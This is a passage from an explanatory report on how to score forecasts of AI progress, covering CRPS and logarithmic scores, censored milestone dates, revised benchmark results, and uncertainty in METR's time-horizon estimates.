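Merrill and colleagues scored each quantile separately and found the problem in the upper tail. For the Freeciv quantities that often decline, the correlation between capability and accuracy at the 90% quantile fell from +0.78 at turn 90 to −0.57 at turn 270. The correlation at the 10% quantile stayed roughly flat.

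To check whether the choice of threshold mattered, they also scored the measles forecasts made 16 weeks ahead at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes. More capable models tended to have better Brier scores at all nine, with correlations between +0.28 and +0.55. The negative correlation under the CRPS therefore probably comes from thresholds higher than almost all the outcomes. Adding a few more yes/no questions within the usual range of outcomes would not have revealed the problem.

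Merrill and colleagues recommend the CRPS, the logarithmic score, or Brier scores at several thresholds in the upper tail. The logarithmic score seems the least suitable of the three, because it does not depend on how far the misplaced probability lies from the outcome.

### Is the result an artefact of the scoring?

Five quantiles do not determine a whole distribution. Merrill and colleagues join them with straight lines to get a CDF, but don't say how they treat the 10% of probability beyond each end. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) uses another approximation, which adds up the quantile scores at the available levels. Both methods can be applied to A's and B's forecasts of the Cybench score. The straight-line calculation here places the 10% beyond each end at the nearest end quantile.

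| Method | CRPS for A | CRPS for B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 14.53 | 16.15 |
| Straight lines between five quantiles | 15.18 | 15.89 |
| Plain average of five quantile scores | 14.55 | 14.89 |

A stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 1.62 to 0.71 or 0.34. The approximation could therefore change the order of two models with similar scores, though it is less likely to reverse a trend across 28 models.

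Merrill and colleagues reply to this objection with an experiment without quantiles. They had four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 continue each series of numbers ten times, and computed the CRPS directly from the ten continuations. The versions had 70 or 405 billion parameters, with or without the additional training that turns a raw model into an assistant. On simulated epidemics 210 days ahead, the larger models did worse than the smaller ones, and the additional training also made forecasts worse. This is good evidence that the straight lines do not cause the effect, although it comes from one family of older models.

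The Llama results also show how a few forecasts can dominate an average.

| CRPS, simulated epidemics, 210 days ahead | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, raw | 190 | 26,000 |
| 70 billion, with additional training | 230 | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 405 billion, raw | 680 | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 405 billion, with additional training | 23,000 | 3.9 × 10⁵⁴ |

No simulated population had more than a million people, so the means cannot be read as numbers of infections. But the medians also get worse with size and more training, and Merrill and colleagues used rank-based tests, which a few enormous values cannot dominate.

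The comparison between the 28 models is less protected from extreme forecasts. A rank correlation limits the influence of an extreme model, but each model's score is an average that one extreme forecast can greatly inflate. On the measles data, several models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while the three Mistral models averaged about 390 to 420. Over 1,339 series, a single forecast with a CRPS of 134 million would be enough to raise the average to 100,000. Leaving out the three Mistral models weakened the correlation at 16 weeks from −0.40 to −0.20, which is not statistically significant.

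For measles 16 weeks ahead, an average of only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90% quantiles, when 90% should have, so most of the forecasts were too low. More capable models came closer to 90%, which means they did better on this measure of calibration, but they did worse on the CRPS. Merrill and colleagues attribute the poor CRPS to routine seasons in which the upper quantile was too high. The low coverage suggests that such seasons were a minority with very large errors.

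In Freeciv, much of the effect comes from treasury, the only one of the six quantities that had a statistically significant negative correlation by itself at turn 270. Without treasury, the correlation for the other three quantities that often decline was −0.26, which is compatible with no effect.

### Would a logarithmic scale change the sign?

Taking logarithms before computing the CRPS would shrink the large misses. In the treasury example, measuring in doublings instead of pieces of gold reduces the bold forecaster's CRPS from six times the cautious forecaster's to about twice. If the bold forecaster's highest value had been 900 instead of 5,000, the ranking would depend on the scale, with the cautious forecaster having the lower (better) CRPS in gold, 75 against 85, and the bold forecaster having the lower one in doublings, 0.194 against 0.202.

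Merrill and colleagues do not report this test for the 28 models, so the sign on a logarithmic scale is unknown. For the Llama models, they took the logarithm of the CRPS itself and still found that size and additional training made each other's effect worse. However, this is different from scoring on a logarithmic scale, because the CRPS still measures the distance between forecast and outcome in numbers of infections.

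They reply that the size of an overshoot "is not an artifact to be controlled away", because it is the failure they want to measure. This is convincing for a hospital that has to pay for every unnecessary bed, but less so for someone who wants to know which forecaster best understood the growth rate.

*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) limits the influence of large quantities in other ways. One of its measures divides the weighted interval score by the outcome and takes the median over questions. Another compares the logarithm of a system's score with the average of that logarithm across all systems on the same question. These measures are useful for checking whether a few questions account for a result, but neither is proper in general, and a median can hide rare, very bad forecasts.

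### What carries over to AI milestones

None of these questions is about an AI milestone. The forecasters were language models, not people, and in most of the tests they were not told what the numbers represented. Telling them sometimes helped a great deal. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and the start date for the COVID-19 data, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. For measles at 20 weeks, adding one sentence to say that the data described a communicable disease raised it from −0.50 to −0.08. But naming the country and period did not help with hyperinflation. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6's output mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices in Brazil, but its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

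How the data were selected also matters. Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth trends had broken, and an intervention cut back every simulated epidemic. This resembles the forecaster's dilemma, since anyone who gave continued growth a reasonable probability was bound to look bad. In the treasury example, the bold forecaster would have the better average CRPS if the treasury reached 5,000 in more than about 14% of cases and 600 in the rest. The Freeciv and measles data were not selected this way, so they are better evidence that models overshoot.

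Merrill and colleagues did not test a series in which accelerating growth continued, because they expected no reversal there and thought the test would add little. That case may be the most relevant one for AI, because revenue and several benchmark results have recently grown faster than forecasters expected. The study therefore doesn't support a general preference for cautious forecasts of AI progress.

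The arithmetic of thresholds carries over to quantities without an upper limit, such as AI revenue or the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Suppose two forecasters both give a 50% chance that the 80% time horizon will exceed 3 hours at the end of 2026, but one forecaster's 90% quantile is 8 hours and the other's is 800 hours. A yes/no question about whether it will exceed 3 hours gives them the same score whatever happens. The problem is much smaller for a benchmark such as Cybench, because no forecast can miss by more than 100 percentage points.

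## Audits of the outcomes: late milestones, revised benchmarks and uncertain measurements

The scores described so far compare a forecast with a known outcome. But an AI milestone may not have happened by scoring day, a benchmark result may later be corrected, or the result may be an estimate with a wide margin of error. Any of these can change which forecaster ranks first, even under a strictly proper rule.

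### Milestones that have not happened yet

If a milestone has not happened by the day of scoring, its date is a *censored outcome*. Scoring only the milestones that AI systems have already reached creates a form of the forecaster's dilemma and favours forecasters who expect early dates.

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show that scoring only the events that have already happened can favour a forecaster who expects them too soon. They simulate 10,000 products that eventually fail. One forecaster, Hannah, knows part of each product's lifetime and forecasts the rest correctly. Another, Penny, knows the same part but expects the remaining time to be half its true average. Over all the products, Hannah has the better CRPS, 0.495 months to Penny's 0.576. After four months, about 21% of the products have failed. If an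 evaluator scores only those, Penny has the better score, 0.237 to Hannah's 0.315.

The remedy is to keep the open cases in the average and score what the forecasts implied about them. Let τ be the scoring day and t the date of the event. The *censored logarithmic score* is

−ln f(t) if the event has happened by τ, and −ln(1 − F(τ)) if it has not.

In the second case, 1 − F(τ) is the probability that the forecaster gave to the event happening after the scoring day. The CRPS needs only a new upper limit. Counting time from the day of the forecast, it becomes

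∫₀^τ (F(s) − 1{t ≤ s})² ds.

If the event hasn't happened, the step function is still 0 at every date up to τ, so the score is the integral of F(s)².

Suppose that two forecasters, C and D, predict when an AI system will reach some milestone. C spreads the probability evenly over the next 4 years and D over the next 10. An evaluator scores them after two years, when the milestone hasn't happened. C's CDF has reached 2/4 and D's 2/10, so C's logarithmic score is −ln 0.5 and D's is −ln 0.8. With s as the number of years since the forecast, C's CRPS is the integral of (s/4)² from 0 to 2, which is 8/48 of a year, and D's is the integral of (s/10)² over the same range, which is 8/300 of a year.

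If the milestone happened after one year, C's density at that date was 1/4 and D's was 1/10, so C scores better. The last row of the table gives the expected scores if D's distribution is the true one, meaning the milestone has a 20% chance of happening within the two years.

| Situation after two years | C, logarithmic | D, logarithmic | C, CRPS in years | D, CRPS in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
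| Not yet happened | 0.69 | **0.22** | 0.167 | **0.027** |
| Happened after one year | **1.39** | 2.30 | **0.42** | 0.73 |
| Expected if D is right | 0.83 | **0.64** | 0.23 | **0.17** |

An evaluator who scored only the milestones that had happened would always rank C first on the logarithmic score, even if D's distribution were exactly right.

Two years without the milestone are only modest evidence against C, since D gave this result 1.6 times the probability C did. After four years without it, C's logarithmic score becomes infinite and its CRPS rises to 1.33, while D's scores are 0.51 and 0.21.

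### What the censored scores reward

These scores come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event such as death or machine failure. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) explain that the scores work because they censor the forecast in the same way as the outcome before comparing the two with a proper score. All the forecast's probability after the scoring day goes into a single category, "not yet".

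The scores are therefore proper, but strictly proper only for the part of the forecast that the evaluator can check. Taggart and colleagues call them *strictly locally proper*. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs about every date up to the scoring day, and can report anything about later dates without penalty. For example, a forecaster could copy D's distribution for the first two years, put the remaining 80% on year three or on the milestone never happening, and get the same score as D after two years.

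The scoring day must also not depend on when the event happens. According to Jonkers and colleagues, this condition holds if the day is fixed in advance. It could fail if someone publishes a scorecard because a milestone has just been reached. In medical studies, patients leave at different times, and the researchers may not know when a patient who died would otherwise have left. For such cases, Jonkers and colleagues average the score over the possible leaving times, using weights that don't depend on the forecast. Some earlier scores used weights that came from the forecast. In one simulation, three of five such scores ranked the true distribution last among five forecasts.

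Small changes to the formula can make it improper. Anand Avati and colleagues proposed a *survival-CRPS* in *Countdown Regression* (2018) and described it as proper. It equals the cut-off CRPS if the event has not happened by the scoring day, but if the event has happened, it also counts the gap between the forecast and the step function after that day. Forecasters are therefore penalized for late probability when the event comes early but get no credit for it when the event is late. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, showed that with a fixed scoring day, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting that the event is certain to happen by that day. If D's distribution is true, the expected survival-CRPS after two years is 0.27 for C and 0.51 for D, so C ranks first even though D's forecast is correct.

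Rindt and colleagues also proved that the censored logarithmic score is proper. In *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) agree that it is strictly proper under certain conditions, but argue that it can fail if some events never happen and some cases have no end of follow-up. Their formula for the expected score leaves out cases that have neither an event nor an end of follow-up. This shouldn't affect an evaluator who records every open milestone as "not yet" on a fixed scoring day, but it does show the danger of losing open cases. If 20 of 100 milestones have happened and the evaluator drops half of the 80 that remain open, the apparent rate rises from 20% to 33%, and so does the forecast that scores best.

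The choice of scoring day can also change a ranking. In the simulation by Taggart and colleagues, Omar knows as much as Hannah but expects the remaining time to be three times as long as it is. Muli knows less but interprets that knowledge correctly. Omar has the better cut-off CRPS after six months (0.380 to Muli's 0.440), but Muli has the better one after twelve (0.920 to Omar's 0.943). Omar's extra knowledge helps most at early dates, and his exaggerated delays worsen his score at later ones. Under the censored logarithmic score, Omar is ahead on both days. Evaluators should therefore choose the scoring day, like the scale, before they know the outcomes.

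Some forecasters give only a single date. Taggart and colleagues show that an evaluator can score a median date, or any other quantile, by replacing any forecast or outcome date later than the scoring day with the scoring day itself. No comparable method exists for a mean date, because the mean depends on dates that the evaluator can't yet check. Even with medians, the scores may not distinguish between forecasters for years. If one person's median is 2030 and another's is 2050, and the milestone hasn't happened by the end of 2028, both get a perfect score of 0. Scoring their full distributions could already distinguish them if one had given a much higher probability to the years before 2029.

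### Results that change after publication

In AI Digest's survey for 2025, the median forecast for OSWorld, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, was 60%. Epoch AI first reported an outcome of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The correction doubled the median forecast's error, from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points. It could also have reversed rankings, since a forecast of 75% would have been further than the median from the first figure but much closer to the second. The appendix of Epoch AI's report still discusses the old figure.

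The outcome for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, is uncertain for a different reason. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best score, 1.13, but that score covers only five of the seven tasks. The highest achievable score ranges from about 1.25 to 2.53 across tasks, so leaving out two can change the average. Epoch AI also points out that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which were not tested, might have scored higher. The true best score at the end of 2025 may therefore have been above 1.13, in which case the close agreement with the median forecast of 1.1 was partly luck.

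SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix real software problems, but some of its tests are faulty. The median forecast was 88% and the outcome was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems explained the difference, because separate analyses suggested an error rate of 5% to 10%. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a system that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. That figure isn't a strict limit, because for 87% of the problems, at least one of the models Epoch AI ran had found a solution that passed.

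Respondents forecast the reported score, so 80.9% is still the right outcome for scoring their forecasts. But the result is weaker evidence that they expected too much of AI systems, because faulty tests may have caused some of the failures. Question writers can avoid some of these disputes by stating which version of a benchmark counts, who decides the result, and when they will stop accepting corrections.

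### An audit of the evidence on AI progress

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked whether the public record of AI results is good enough to support dated forecasts, using evidence up to 12 August 2026. Costa selected 62 AI systems, of which 27 are closed and 35 are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download them. The record also includes 12 benchmark versions and 144 events: 62 model releases, 62 benchmark results and 20 other events, such as corrections and changes of method. Costa found three bottlenecks.

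The first problem is that different kinds of data rarely exist for the same system. Many forecasts extrapolate from the computation that developers use to train AI systems, so they need systems whose training computation and capability are both known. Estimates of training computation exist for 43 of the 62 systems and METR's time horizons exist for 26, but only seven systems have both. All 35 open-weight systems have a computation estimate but no time horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems have no computation estimate. The gaps depend on what developers choose to disclose, so they are not random.

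Changes to benchmarks also limit how well forecasts can be scored. METR has replaced its original task set, Time Horizon 1.0, with version 1.1, and seven systems in the record have results on both. Costa estimates that one doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponds to 1.206 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. The figure would be 1 if the new version had multiplied every horizon by the same factor.

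This could make an accurate forecast look wrong. Suppose somebody correctly predicted that the longest time horizon would grow eightfold, or three doublings, on version 1.0. On version 1.1, the estimated growth would be 3.6 doublings, or about twelvefold, so the forecast would look 0.6 doublings too low. That estimate is based on only seven systems, however, and the true figure could be anywhere from about eightfold to eighteenfold.

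In a comparison of six systems on the benchmark MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the result depended heavily on the scale. Costa measured how strongly the new scores rise with the old ones, where 1 again means a uniform shift, and found 0.976 using log odds, 1.312 using percentages and 1.984 using the logarithms of the scores. With so few systems, the two comparisons had an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 1 only if it was about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions.

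The remaining weakness is that one source, METR's Time Horizon 1.1, supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record, or 73.2%. These results share the same tasks and methods, so a flaw in the tasks could affect all of them. By a standard measure of concentration, the record is only as diverse as one drawn equally from 1.85 sources. The 73.2% figure may overstate the problem, because it may count each system twice. METR publishes horizons at both 50% and 80% reliability, and 52 is exactly twice the number of systems with a METR result. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%.

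The audit is a single-author preprint, and Costa chose the systems partly because their records suited the analysis, so the percentages describe this sample and not all AI systems. Costa also didn't score any forecasts. But the practical recommendations still seem sound. Forecasters should name the benchmark version and explain how they would convert results from a later one. They should also decide in advance how to test their forecasts, preferably with proper scoring rules rather than interval coverage.

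### Measurements with a wide margin of error

In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

Suppose one forecaster had predicted a horizon of 2 to 9 hours and another had predicted 50 to 200 hours. Both intervals overlap METR's, so a test that checks only for overlap would count both forecasts as correct, even though the bottom of the second interval is more than five times the top of the first. A less precise measurement has a wider interval, so more forecasts pass such a test.

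Scoring forecasts against the estimate alone, as if it had no error, is also a mistake. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) credits a 2017 paper by Ferro with showing that errors in the observations can make scores misleading. Suppose a forecaster's belief about the true value is a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the measurement adds an independent error with standard deviation e. The measured value then has a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). Under a proper score, reporting this wider distribution gives the best expected score, so a forecaster who honestly reports their belief about the true value looks overconfident.

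One solution is to add the measurement error to every forecast, which gives a distribution for the *measured* value, and then score that distribution against the measurement. If the forecast is a set of simulated outcomes, the evaluator can add a random error to each one. The score is proper as long as the evaluator models the error correctly and in the same way for all forecasters.

Another solution is to correct the score so that its average over the possible errors equals the score the forecast would have received against the true value. Ferro proposed a class of scores that account for observation error, and later work has compared several such approaches. An unbiased measurement error with standard deviation e adds e² on average to the squared error of a forecast's mean. This addition is the same for every forecaster, so it doesn't affect their expected ranking. The same error adds e²/(2σ²)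 on average to the logarithmic score of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, which penalises narrow forecasts more. If the Cybench result had an error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, this would add 0.125 to A's expected score and only 0.026 to B's, and subtracting these amounts would remove the bias.

Brehmer and Gneiting connect their method for repairing improper scoring rules with the problem of measurement error. *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (2021) addresses how such error affects tests of whether two forecasters are equally good.

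We can apply the first solution to the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. We treat the two forecast intervals as central 80% intervals of bell curves on a doubling scale, and add a third forecaster whose interval is 8 to 40 hours. If METR's error also follows a bell curve on this scale, the width of its 95% interval implies a standard deviation of 0.69 doublings. The table gives logarithmic scores under four readings of the same measurement.

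| Forecast, in hours | Exactly 16 hours | 16 hours, with error | 21.6 hours, with error | At least 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 9 | 3.31 | 2.55 | 3.33 | 4.44 |
| 8 to 40 | **0.84** | **1.06** | **1.08** | 0.56 |
| 50 to 200 | 6.41 | 4.19 | 3.22 | **0.00** |

The forecast of 8 to 40 hours is clearly best under the first three readings, but an overlap test would not have distinguished it from the others. Allowing for the error reduces its lead, as it should when the outcome is uncertain.

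The order of the other two forecasts depends on how we read METR's estimate. The midpoint of its interval, 8.5 to 55 hours, is 21.6 hours on the doubling scale rather than 16, and with that value the highest forecast moves slightly ahead of the lowest. The last column takes "at least 16 hours" literally and scores the estimate as a censored outcome, so each score depends only on the probability of a horizon above 16 hours. The highest forecast then comes first, because this method doesn't penalise forecasts for predicting too long a horizon. But METR's interval includes horizons well below 16 hours, so the true horizon may be shorter than the literal reading allows. Anyone who writes a forecasting question about time horizons should decide beforehand how to treat results near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

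### Testing the curves behind METR's estimates

METR calculates its margin of error on the assumption that its statistical method is right. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used proper scoring rules to check whether another method fits the data better. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 software tasks. Each task has a "human time", usually the average time taken by the software engineers who solved it. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

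For each AI system, METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success on a task of a given human time. The 50% time horizon is the point where the curve falls to 50%. METR's method assumes that the log odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time increases. As their baseline, Nguyen and Fithian used a version, already tested by METR, in which this line has the same slope for every AI system. They compared it with two alternatives:

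- *Model 1* replaces the straight line with a flexible curve that all the AI systems share.
- *Model 2* also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and allows for similarities between related tasks and between repeated attempts at the same task.

The 228 tasks belong to 79 families of related tasks. Nguyen and Fithian divided the families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and scored its predictions for the fifth, then repeated this until every group had been left out once. Keeping each family in one group prevents a model from doing well just because it was fitted to a very similar task.

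They used the logarithmic score, the Brier score and the *elementary score*, which tests a time horizon directly using the threshold decisions from Schervish's theorem. At the 50% level, a model receives a penalty of 0.5 whenever an AI system fails a task shorter than its estimated horizon or solves a longer one. At the 80% level, the penalty is 0.8 for a failure on a shorter task and 0.2 for a success on a longer one, because a system should fail only a small share of the tasks below its 80% horizon.

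With elementary scores at two levels, this makes four scores. Nguyen and Fithian calculated each with three ways of weighting the tasks and families, which gives 12 comparisons. Both new models had better average scores than the baseline in all 12, and the baseline had scored better than METR's original method in 11.

The evidence is much weaker for individual AI systems, where most of the 95% intervals for the difference include zero. Much of the improvement comes from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Repeated attempts also provide less information than independent ones would. If they were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one system at one task would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Nguyen and Fithian therefore based their intervals for the overall comparison on the 79 families rather than the individual attempts.

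The new curves differ from the straight line mainly for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. In this range, longer tasks are barely harder for AI systems. An increase in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An evaluator who measures forecast errors in doublings would treat the two as equal because both are tenfold increases.

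For some systems with short horizons, the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. Those intervals therefore understate the uncertainty, because they don't account for the choice of model. METR's horizons still correlate almost perfectly with the general ability that Model 2 estimates for each system (R² = 0.996, after rescaling), so they may be a good measure of relative capability even where they poorly estimate the length of task a system can complete.

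All these comparisons use METR's tasks, so they cannot show whether the results would hold for other work. They also provide little information about Claude Mythos Preview, because the three models give nearly the same results for the strongest systems. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, well short of the 55 hours at the top of Claude Mythos Preview's interval. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume in advance that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate for longer tasks.
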